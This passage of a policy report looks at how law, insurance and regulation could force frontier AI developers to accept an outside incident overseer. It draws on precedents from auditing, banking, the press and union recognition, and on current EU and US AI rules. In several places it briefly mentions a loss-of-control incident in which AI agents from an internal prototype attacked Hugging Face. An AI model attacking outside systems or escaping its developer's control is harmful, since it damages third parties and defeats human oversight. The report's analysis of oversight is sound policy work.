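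AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes involving investors more directly by having developers issue catastrophe bonds, which pay regular interest but can lose investors their money if a defined AI disaster happens. The interest investors demanded would be a rough public estimate of the risk. The Panel could be well suited to deciding whether a disaster met the definition. But investors can price such a bond sensibly only if they have good information about the developer.

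### Whether insurers can do the job

Insurers look like the most promising gatekeepers, because they lose money when things go wrong and have long made customers take precautions. But they are now mostly backing away from AI. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. Among developers, OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds, so insurers have little hold over either.

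Pressure on the developers' customers might work better. The AI Underwriting Company, the insurer that donates to AVERI, offers cover of up to $50 million to businesses whose AI agents meet its standard, and outside testers check the agents every quarter. If many businesses had to meet such a standard to get insurance, they would prefer models that helped them meet it. Insurers would then have some influence over developers they do not insure, but mainly over the products those developers sell. That influence would not extend to an internal prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

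An insurer's interests can also conflict with an overseer's. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that liability insurers can save money either by preventing harm or by helping customers avoid legal blame for it, for example by destroying records of their negligence. If a Panel report proved a developer negligent, the developer's insurer could have to pay large claims, so it might welcome the Panel's inspections but object to the Panel publishing its findings.

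Experts disagree about whether insurers can price AI risks. CSIS relies on an assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which found that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. One problem is that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI. Another is that a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers normally count on most customers having no accident in a given year. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect these worries to prove exaggerated, because some existing policies already pay AI claims and a specialist market is forming.

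Evidence from cyber insurance supports both sides. Trout reports that cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. But Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers in the same market competed on price, made shallow security demands and may have encouraged ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer that charges enough can profit without making its customers safer.

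Trout concludes from this and other cases that insurers price known risks fairly well, even when the odds are very uncertain, as they have done with nuclear accidents. They fail badly when they have not thought of the risk, as with terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. An outside investigator could help by publicising failures that insurers had not imagined.

### Making insurance compulsory

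Some researchers would solve the problem of voluntary insurance by making it compulsory. Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory insurance over current plans for licensed private auditors, because developers would typically choose and pay those auditors. Developers would pay insurers too, but an insurer stands to lose a lot of money if it overlooks a serious danger.

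Trout, who works for the AI Underwriting Company, proposes requiring only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only for certain catastrophes. They would need about $2 billion or more of cover and could not use captives, the subsidiaries through which large companies insure themselves. Insurers he spoke to might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of around 6 to 10 percent, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. He expects the ordinary market to fail if the requirement goes much beyond $500 million.

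He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and to threaten that if they don't, existing insurers will have to cover them jointly. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would have good reason to fund safety research, because the insurer would benefit whichever developer used the results. LawAI makes a similar point about fire insurers, which gain when one fireproof house also protects its neighbours.

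The drawback of a mutual for an uninvited overseer is that developers would own the insurer and might agree among themselves that nobody needed the Panel's approval. Trout thinks that members of a mutual would watch one another closely, since each would help pay for the others' accidents, and he points to successful mutuals in other industries. Developers would not own the insurers if outside companies provided joint cover, but he expects that arrangement to bring higher premiums and less investment in safety.

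CSIS doubts that the nuclear model transfers neatly to AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places, and an accident at one would be a single local event. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies, and lawyers could spend years arguing over which losses belonged to the same catastrophe. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors, sponsored the CSIS research.

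Compulsory insurance would still change the developer's choice more than anything a group of banks could do. If the law required the developer to have insurance, and its insurer insisted on the Panel's approval, the developer could not legally operate if it refused the Panel. But Trout doesn't expect the market to produce such an insurer by itself, so a legislature would have to act first.

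## How law has forced companies to accept overseers they opposed

Besides requiring insurance, legislatures have overruled companies' refusals by creating public regulators, giving legal effect to private bodies' verdicts, making companies choose among approved overseers, and compelling them to recognise bodies that proved they had support. These methods differ most in who picks the overseer.

| What the law does | Who picks the overseer | Example | What a company risks by refusing |
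|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a public regulator | The government | US auditing, 2002 | The right to do business |
| Gives a private verdict legal effect | Nobody, until regulators rely on its verdicts | US bond ratings, 1936 | Some of its buyers |
| Makes companies choose an approved body | The company, from a list | British newspapers, 2013 | Heavy legal costs, in theory |
| Compels recognition after proof of support | The people the body represents | US trade unions, 1935 | An order to bargain |

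### A regulator for auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely oversaw themselves. They reviewed one another's work every three years, and a Public Oversight Board, funded by the firms' dues, supervised these reviews. When the Board prepared in 2000 to investigate whether firms were breaking the rules against owning shares in the companies they audited, the profession's leaders refused to pay for the investigation.

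The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved accounts that hid large debts. A month later Deloitte, the rival whose turn it was to review Andersen, announced that Andersen's quality controls were adequate. The Public Oversight Board then voted to dissolve itself in protest at a plan for a new body. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, had discussed the plan with the big accounting firms but not with the Board.

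Accountants lobbied against a Senate bill to create a strong independent regulator. They might have won if the telecoms company WorldCom had not admitted in June 2002 to misstating $3.8 billion. A month later, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with only three votes against it. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation. The SEC appoints its members.

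A firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it can audit a company listed in the United States, and a registered firm must give inspectors its working papers. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and can fine or expel them. Listed companies pay most of its budget through a compulsory fee, so auditors can't cut off its funding as they did its predecessor's. The PCAOB also rewards cooperation by keeping its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

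China refused for more than a decade to let the PCAOB inspect auditors there. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The ban threatened some of China's largest companies, and in 2022 China agreed to admit the inspectors. That December the PCAOB announced it had obtained complete access for the first time.

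A law that forbade developers to release models without registering with an inspector would work in much the same way. But it might make another body the inspector, even if the Incident Panel had exposed the scandal that led to the law. After Enron, Congress created a new body instead of giving the Public Oversight Board new powers.

### The clearing house that supervised New York's banks

Private supervision had a better record in banking, at least among banks that accepted it. New York's banks set up a clearing house in 1853 to settle the cheques they held against one another. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the clearing house inspected member banks that became the subject of rumours and published the results. It suspended or expelled banks that did not pass.

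Expulsion was a serious punishment because it made a bank's daily business harder and warned depositors that something was wrong. The members also had good reason to watch each other, because in a panic they issued emergency certificates that they jointly guaranteed, and each could lose money if another was hiding bad loans.

The clearing house could do little about institutions that left. In 1903 it told the trust companies that used its services to hold larger cash reserves. These companies were lightly regulated rivals to the banks, and most of them left rather than comply. When panic struck in October 1907, the trusts suffered the worst runs, and the Knickerbocker Trust had to close its doors.

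The Federal Reserve, which Congress created in 1913, took over the clearing house's emergency role and gained the power to examine its own member banks. Federal examiners had already been inspecting nationally chartered banks alongside the clearing house since the 1860s, so Rosenbacke and colleagues simplify slightly when they describe this history as supervision that began by agreement and was later taken over by statute.

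Rosenbacke and colleagues think that a contract between AI developers and an outside supervisor could start in the same way, but they expect it to bind only willing developers. A developer facing an order to halt years of work could withdraw, restructure, or move the work somewhere the contract did not apply. The trusts' departure supports this view. Developers also need each other less than banks did, since a developer that left the arrangement would still have its customers and computing power.

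### When regulators borrow a private verdict

Bond ratings are the nearest precedent for giving legal force to an outside body that companies did not invite. John Moody began grading railway bonds in 1909 and sold the grades to investors. He did not need the railways' permission because he could gather the information himself. In 1936 American bank regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to the recognised rating manuals to identify them. A borrower could now lose some buyers because of a poor grade, even if it had never asked to be graded.

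A government could use the Incident Panel's findings similarly, for example by barring public hospitals from using any model with a serious fault that the Panel has reported and the developer has not fixed. This would give the Panel power over developers without its having to enter their offices.

The danger is that the law comes to depend on a body that nobody supervises. American regulators kept relying on credit ratings after the rating agencies began charging the borrowers they rated, which gave them a reason to be generous. High ratings for bad mortgage securities contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings.

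### A press regulator that newspapers could ignore

British newspapers had long run their own complaints body. In 2011, the public learned that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of a murdered schoolgirl. A public inquiry led by the judge Brian Leveson recommended that the press create a new regulator, independent of editors and politicians, and that a separate body check whether the regulator met a set standard.

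British politicians did not want to be seen passing a law to regulate the press, so in 2013 they put the standard for press regulators in a royal charter, a formal grant from the Crown. The charter set up the Press Recognition Panel to judge any regulator that applied for approval. Applying was voluntary, and so was joining an approved regulator.

Most large newspaper groups rejected the charter, which they considered a route to state control. They set up the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in 2014 and never applied for approval. A company controlled by the publishers funds it. IPSO can fine members up to £1 million but fined none in its first decade. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* joined neither system and handled complaints themselves.

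IMPRESS, a much smaller regulator, did apply, and the Press Recognition Panel approved it in October 2016. The newspapers' trade association challenged the approval in court and lost. IMPRESS now had official recognition of its independence, which its rival would not seek, but its members were mostly small local and online publishers. Max Mosley's funding made IMPRESS easier for the big newspapers to dismiss, though they had rejected the charter before he began funding it.

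Parliament had meant to give newspapers a strong reason to join an approved regulator. Under section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a publisher that had not joined one would normally have had to pay both sides' costs when sued for libel or invasion of privacy, even if it won. The rule would not have applied to cases that an approved regulator's arbitration scheme could not have handled, and judges could have departed from it when applying it would be unfair. A publisher that had joined would normally not have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost, because the claimant could have used cheap arbitration instead.

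But section 40 could not take effect until a minister brought it into force, and no minister did. Newspapers campaigned against it, arguing that a wealthy person could ruin a paper by suing over a true story. The objection was reasonable, and even the *Guardian*, which had not joined IPSO, raised it. The government announced in 2018 that it would not activate section 40, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. A separate rule that exposed publishers outside a recognised regulator to punitive damages had taken effect in 2015, but it covered only outrageous conduct and led no large newspaper to join IMPRESS.

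Official approval gave IMPRESS a good answer to the charge that it had appointed itself, but newspapers lost almost nothing by ignoring it. Its own members never got the protection from legal costs that would have made membership valuable. The newspapers could keep section 40 out of force without winning a vote in Parliament, by persuading one minister after another to wait. The PCAOB's powers did not depend on such a later political decision.

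Nobody knows whether section 40 would have led the newspapers to join IMPRESS. They might instead have changed IPSO so that it qualified, which would have satisfied Leveson's purpose without helping IMPRESS. The same could happen under plans for independent verification organisations, the licensed private assessors that Fathom promotes. If developers must choose a licensed assessor, they may prefer to help start one rather than accept the Incident Panel. The outcome will then depend on how strict the licensing is.

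### How American workers make an employer recognise a union

Labour law gives the people a body represents, and not the company, the power to choose it. In the United States the National Labor Relations Board runs the process, which NLRB's *Conduct Elections* explains:

1. A union files a petition showing that at least 30 percent of the employees it wants to represent support an election.
2. Board officials check that the union is qualified and that no existing contract or recent election stands in the way. The employer must post a notice telling workers about the petition.
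3. The two sides try to agree on who can vote, when and where. If they can't, a regional director of the Board holds a hearing and can order an election on terms the director sets.
4. Employees vote, and a majority of the votes cast decides the result.
5. Either side has seven days to object. The Board sets the result aside if an employer or union created so much confusion or fear that workers could not choose freely.
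6. Otherwise the Board certifies a winning union as the only bargaining agent for those employees, and the employer breaks the law if it refuses to bargain.

The employer gets no vote at any stage, though it can argue about who belongs in the group the union would represent and campaign against the union. Certification normally protects the union's status for a year even if workers change their minds, so the employer cannot stall for a few months and then announce that the union has lost support.

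A union that wins an election may still not get a contract, because the law requires the employer to bargain in good faith but does not require either side to make a concession. Black similarly argues in *Calling Regulators to Account* that accountability in general has two sides, and that an organisation can go through the formal process without changing anything in practice.

### Resistance to the Wagner Act

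Before the 1930s, American employers could usually fire workers for joining a union, and some hired only workers who promised not to join one. A 1933 law gave workers a right to organise but no good way to enforce it. Many companies responded by setting up their own unions, which had about 2.5 million workers by 1935. These unions could raise complaints, but management funded the unions and could close them down.

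The Wagner Act of 1935 created a national labour board and required employers to bargain with unions. It also banned employers from running or financing a union, so a company could no longer use a union it had set up itself as a reason to refuse one it opposed. Frontier developers face no such general ban, and can cite their own safety committees as a reason they don't need the Panel.

Many employers disobeyed the new law. Lawyers for the American Liberty League, a group of wealthy opponents of President Franklin Roosevelt, argued that the law was unconstitutional and advised employers to disregard it. According to the NLRB's *1937 Act Held Constitutional*, federal courts issued nearly 100 injunctions against the act's operation, which effectively paralysed the Board.

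Jones & Laughlin, one of the employers that disobeyed, was a steel company that fired ten workers for promoting a union at its plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The Board ordered it to offer them their jobs back and make up their lost pay. Teaching American History's *National Labor Relations Board v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp* recounts that the company did not comply and an appeals court then refused to enforce the order. In April 1937 the Supreme Court upheld the act by five votes to four. The next month, Jones & Laughlin's workers chose the union by 17,028 votes to 7,207.

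Some of the biggest companies had already given in before the ruling. General Motors recognised the car workers' union in February 1937, after strikers had occupied its plants in Flint, Michigan, for six weeks. U.S. Steel recognised the steelworkers' union in March without a strike. The law was therefore only part of the reason companies accepted unions. Both companies would have been less willing to settle if their workers had been unable to stop production.

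The ruling did not end all resistance. Four other steel companies, including Republic and Bethlehem, refused to sign a contract, and in May 1937 police killed ten demonstrators near Republic's mill in Chicago. Some employers claimed that they were obeying the law because they were willing to talk, even though they would not put anything in writing. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1941, six years after the act. A law that required AI developers to "cooperate" with an overseer would probably need a similar series of rulings to define the word.

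### Four years after a union victory

An employer can still hold out for years after its workers vote for a union. Workers at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse in New York voted for the Amazon Labor Union in 2022. Reuters' *Amazon must negotiate with Staten Island warehouse workers, NLRB says* (2026) reports that the National Labor Relations Board ordered Amazon in April 2026 to bargain with the union, which represents some 5,000 workers.

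An employer that wants to challenge a union's certification in court must first refuse to bargain and wait for the Board to rule the refusal illegal. It can then appeal that ruling. The Board's order therefore also let Amazon contest the 2022 election in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can Contest NYC Union in Court After NLRB Decision* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *NLRB Says Amazon's Union Vote Challenges Fall Short*, reports that the Board was defending the order before a federal appeals court in October. The Board cannot fine an employer for refusing to bargain, so the employer can delay at little expense. A frontier developer that won a similar delay could release several generations of models before it had to answer an overseer's questions about the first.

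American workers can also show support for a union by signing cards. Under a 2023 Board decision called *Cemex*, once a majority has signed, the employer must either recognise the union or promptly ask for an election itself. FreightWaves' *Teamsters claim victory over Amazon at NLRB, next step likely more challenging* describes how workers tried this at an Amazon warehouse in San Francisco in October 2024. The site manager would not take their letter, so a union representative left it at his feet. Amazon neither recognised the union nor asked for an election. In June 2026 a judge at the Board ordered it to recognise the union, though he wrote that he was "compelled" to follow the Board's guidance. Amazon said it would appeal.

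The *Cemex* rule may not last long enough to help those workers. Republicans gained a 3-1 majority on the Board in August 2026, giving them the three votes traditionally needed to overturn a precedent, and Mondaq's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026) expects them to overrule *Cemex*. The Supreme Court declined in October to hear the Cemex company's own challenge, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*, but the Board can still overrule the decision itself. When an agency writes the rules for recognition, each change of government can alter who qualifies.

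### The ballot in Coventry

Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, decides whether an employer must recognise a union. The union must first ask the employer for recognition, and can apply to the Committee if the employer refuses. The Committee checks the union's support, settles which workers the claim covers, and then either declares the union recognised or orders a ballot. Parliament made recognition easier for unions to win from 6 April 2026.

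| Stage | United States | Britain before April 2026 | Britain now |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get a ballot | 30% of employees show support | 10% are members, and a majority would probably favour recognition | 10% are members |
| To win it | A majority of votes cast | A majority of votes cast, including at least 40% of the whole unit | A majority of votes cast |

The GMB union made its attempts to win recognition at Amazon's warehouse in Coventry under the old rules. GMB says it had 718 members there in April 2023 and believed this was just over half the workforce, because Amazon had reported 1,400 employees the previous December. After the union applied, Amazon's lawyers put the workforce at 2,749. The union could no longer show that a majority would probably support it, and it withdrew because a rejection would have barred it from trying again for three years.

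GMB says Amazon hired people to dilute support for the union. Amazon denied manipulating workforce numbers, Personnel Today reported. The timing is also less certain than GMB suggests, because the 1,400 figure was four months old when GMB asked for recognition, and some of the hiring may have happened before that request.

The union applied again in March 2024. The Committee found that 35.62 percent of the bargaining unit belonged to the union, thought that a majority would probably favour recognition, and ordered a ballot. The two sides took until mid-June to agree on how the union could reach workers inside the warehouse. GMB says each worker could attend one 45-minute meeting with the union, while Amazon told workers to attend as many as seven of its own.

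In July, 1,281 workers voted for recognition and 1,309 voted against it. BBC News' *Amazon workers narrowly reject union in historic vote* put the margin at 28 votes, so the result would have been reversed if 15 people had voted for recognition instead of against it. Amazon had displayed QR codes that generated an email cancelling a worker's GMB membership. The company told the BBC that employees had asked how to leave. GMB counts 36 people who used the codes and did not rejoin, which it points out is more than the margin, but nobody knows how they voted or whether they would have left anyway. The Committee never decided whether the codes were unfair, because GMB complained only after learning the result, when the deadline had passed.

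The new thresholds would have helped GMB more in its first attempt than in its second. In 2023 its members made up about 26 percent of the enlarged workforce, which would now be enough to get a ballot. In 2024 the union won the votes of 42.5 percent of the whole unit, more than the 40 percent then required, but lost because more people voted no.

A further reform aims to stop employers from avoiding union recognition by hiring more workers. According to A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar*, from October 2026 the size of the bargaining unit would be fixed when the Committee receives an application. But a union must still write to the employer before it applies, according to the official notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). An employer could use that warning to start hiring before the size is fixed.

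Parliament has also made it harder for an employer to block a union by signing a deal with a friendlier one. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026), an independent union's application can now go ahead even if the employer recognised a non-independent union after receiving the independent union's request, provided the application arrives in time. A law that compelled developers to recognise an overseer would need a similar rule, or a developer could hire a lenient evaluator as soon as the Panel wrote to it.

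Few employers fight as hard as Amazon. In the year to March 2026 the Committee received 76 applications for recognition and held only 11 ballots. It declared unions recognised without a ballot in 16 cases, and in another 19 the employer and union reached a voluntary agreement during the process. An employer that expects to lose has little reason to pay for a campaign, so a legal procedure can lead to agreements even when it isn't completed.

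### Who would vote for an AI overseer

A union's standing depends on the support of the workers it represents. In July 2026 a federal appeals court struck down a National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) rule that had protected unions from challenge for up to a year after a workplace changed owners. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Strikes Down NLRB's Successor Bar Doctrine* (2026) explains that the court would not let the NLRB protect a union that had lost its majority, because federal labor law requires majority support. The Incident Panel cannot yet prove majority support because nobody has decided whose support counts.

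A developer's employees would be the easiest group to count, and they know the most about what happens inside the company. But they would choose someone to protect their own interests, which may include the value of their shares, and most of the people a dangerous model might hurt don't work there.

Customers are a larger group with a wider range of interests. However, the developer holds the customer list and could enlarge it by giving away accounts, much as GMB says Amazon enlarged its workforce in Coventry. Customers may also want a more obliging model. Hugging Face, moreover, was not an OpenAI customer in any sense that would have given it a say over the agents that attacked it.

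If the group is everyone a serious accident could harm, it includes most of the population. Only a government could hold a ballot of that group, and governments already hold elections. A legislature that wanted to act for the whole public could create a regulator instead, as Congress did for auditors.

Lawmakers can name organisations to speak for people, rather than counting individuals. The Alaskan citizens' councils that Congress required after the *Exxon Valdez* spill have seats for local towns and fishing groups. Britain has given consumer panels a legal mandate to represent consumers to particular regulators, though Black finds that the panels' capacity varies and their position is unclear. Such bodies can speak for people who would never organise a petition, but those people did not choose them.

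A narrower electorate might be workable for some risks. Suppose a law listed 2,000 operators of hospitals, banks, power grids and large software services, all of which a runaway AI agent could attack. If 600 of them (30 percent) signed a petition, the operators would vote on whether the Panel should represent them. If the Panel won, developers would have to answer its questions about incidents that affected the operators' systems. The Panel would then represent a definite group and have a limited job. Many of the operators would also be the developers' customers, so the law would have to forbid developers from offering them discounts before the vote. American labour law similarly forbids employers from raising pay to influence a union election.

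## Which legal mandates now reach frontier AI developers

The European Commission has the strongest mandate now in force, and can have experts of its choosing examine a model. American state laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The federal government has relied on voluntary testing, except in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic. No law yet lets hospitals, banks or anyone else vote on who should oversee AI developers.

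### The European Commission can choose the evaluator

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU later scrambled to modify it to cover generative AI. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a level that frontier models passed some time ago. Companies that offer such models in the EU must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

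Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to enforce these duties, and it acts through its AI Office. The following articles let it go further in stages:

1. It can ask a company for documents and information (Article 91).
2. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to it, including the source code (Article 92).
3. It can ask the company to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

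The act words these steps as requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that refuses any of them. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The company has a right to be heard first and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They must be independent of every AI provider, and the company being evaluated does not choose them. The Incident Panel's members could qualify, but they would work for the Commission under its confidentiality rules. The Panel could also take its evidence to the act's scientific panel of independent experts, which can formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

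Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act, but the main delay it wanted was for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The slow enforcement of the Digital Services Act is a reason not to expect quick results from the new powers.

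In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the EU AI Act's code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the act. Its head of global affairs said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but it is still subject to the AI Act and the AI Office's powers. It avoids the code's extra commitments, including one to have outside evaluators test risky models in most cases. However, it has to prove by other means that it complies with the act, and the Commission has warned companies outside the code that they may get more requests for information and access. Refusing the code has fairly minor consequences, but a developer that wants to avoid the AI Office's oversight has to keep its models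 out of the EU.

The act is weaker against models that a company does not release, because its duties mostly apply only when a company offers a model in the EU. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so the Commission might have struggled to use these powers over it.

### What American states require

State laws give outsiders much less access. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The dates for these laws come mainly from a summary by the lawyer Jonathan Tam (Tam, in *United States*).

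| Law | Starts | Who oversees | What they can see | Can a developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Attorney general and emergency services office | Published safety frameworks; incident reports | No: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator | Similar documents; incident reports within 72 hours | No: up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
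| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Independent auditors | What they need to check compliance each year | No |
| Connecticut pilot | Authorised May 2026 | Up to five approved verification organisations | Whatever a volunteer shows them | Yes |
| California SB 813 | January 2027 | Approved verification organisations | Whatever a volunteer shows them | Yes |

SB 53 does not let California inspect a model or order a company to stop using one. It also counts loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face might not have to be reported as a loss of control.

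Connecticut's pilot and California's SB 813 concern independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private assessors that Fathom promotes. In Connecticut, certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it from liability, according to AI Frontiers. An earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 is a voluntary framework under which a state agency sets requirements for IVOs' expertise, methods and independence.

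Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls meet California law. They can't have a financial interest likely to impair their objectivity, and they can't assign anyone who was responsible for the same work at the company during the previous year. But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* stresses that neither law requires a developer to get an audit. The Panel might have to register before it could audit a developer's compliance with state law, but registering would not give it access to the developer.

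Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association opposed them because they would add to a patchwork of standards. A developer can more easily support oversight that it can decline, but OpenAI also urged Congress to pass mandatory national requirements.

California may soon go further. Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to speed up both laws and consider placing IVOs inside frontier companies. Two months later he released recommendations that would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to turn most of these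 proposals into law.

### An order to test and an order to stop

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. A developer can therefore refuse access without breaking the law.

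The same month, the government imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Eastland and Cook report that Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's demands excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

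The export controls gave no evaluator access to Anthropic, but they had a larger immediate effect than any invited evaluator's report. They were also hard to predict, because these companies complained that officials decided case by case, while a developer can prepare for an evaluation if it knows the standard. An outside overseer would gain little from export controls unless officials chose to act on its findings.

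### A regulator modelled on FINRA

Those complaints helped produce a plan for a new regulator. In July, Eastland and Cook reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for an independent body that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by them. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

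Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan that week. Industry would fund a federally supervised standards body whose independent technical experts would review models. Companies would submit a model up to 30 days before release so that the body could test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. They would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process was shown to work, they could not deploy a model in the United States without review. Altman and Musk praised the idea.

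The later step matters most, because FINRA's authority depends on firms being unable to do business without it. Until that step is taken, Hassabis's body would have much the same problem as existing evaluators. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom are former US government AI officials, raise this problem in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They want developers to commit money and access together for several years, including access to internal models, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either.

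Nguyen and colleagues would also bar AI companies from funding decisions about what counts as safe. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues want seats for allied governments and public interest groups, because foreign regulators may not trust an American body that industry pays for. The Panel would have a better chance of a role under this design than under Hassabis's, but someone would still have to invite it.

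Antitrust law also poses a problem for a body that developers run themselves. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. A board of developers that told one member to delay a model would invite a similar complaint. Close government supervision would make the body easier to defend, as it does for FINRA, and a law could settle the matter by stating what the members may decide together.

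### What the federal bills would add

Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law, but several proposals would create one. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June and introduced the bill in July. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill.

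| Proposal | Who picks the evaluator | Access | Who can stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as far as the assessment reasonably needs them | The commerce secretary | Bars new state duties on the same subjects |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Sponsors promise outside checks without naming who would choose | Sponsors promise more transparency | Government, through "targeted emergency authority" | States can go further |
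| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department, and developers may pay them | Regular reviews of each developer and its models | A federal judge, at the department's request | Overrides some state laws |

The table's FRONTIER row follows the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the SAFE AI row follows the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Details of Anthropic's draft come from CNA and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

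The FRONTIER Act would apply its strictest rules to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment, including of models it used only internally. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Developers could impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

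The IVO would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. The bill would fine a developer for failing to respond but not for rejecting the recommendations, though later regulations could require some corrections.

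An IVO that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the danger continued. The developer could get a hearing, and later a court review, but defying an order could cost it $10 million a day. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, so a model that caused many smaller accidents might never meet that test.

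The bill's timetable has a weakness like the one that left British newspapers free to ignore IMPRESS. Developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the department had licensed one with room for a client. The department would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days, but if it licensed nobody, the duty to hire an IVO would not start.

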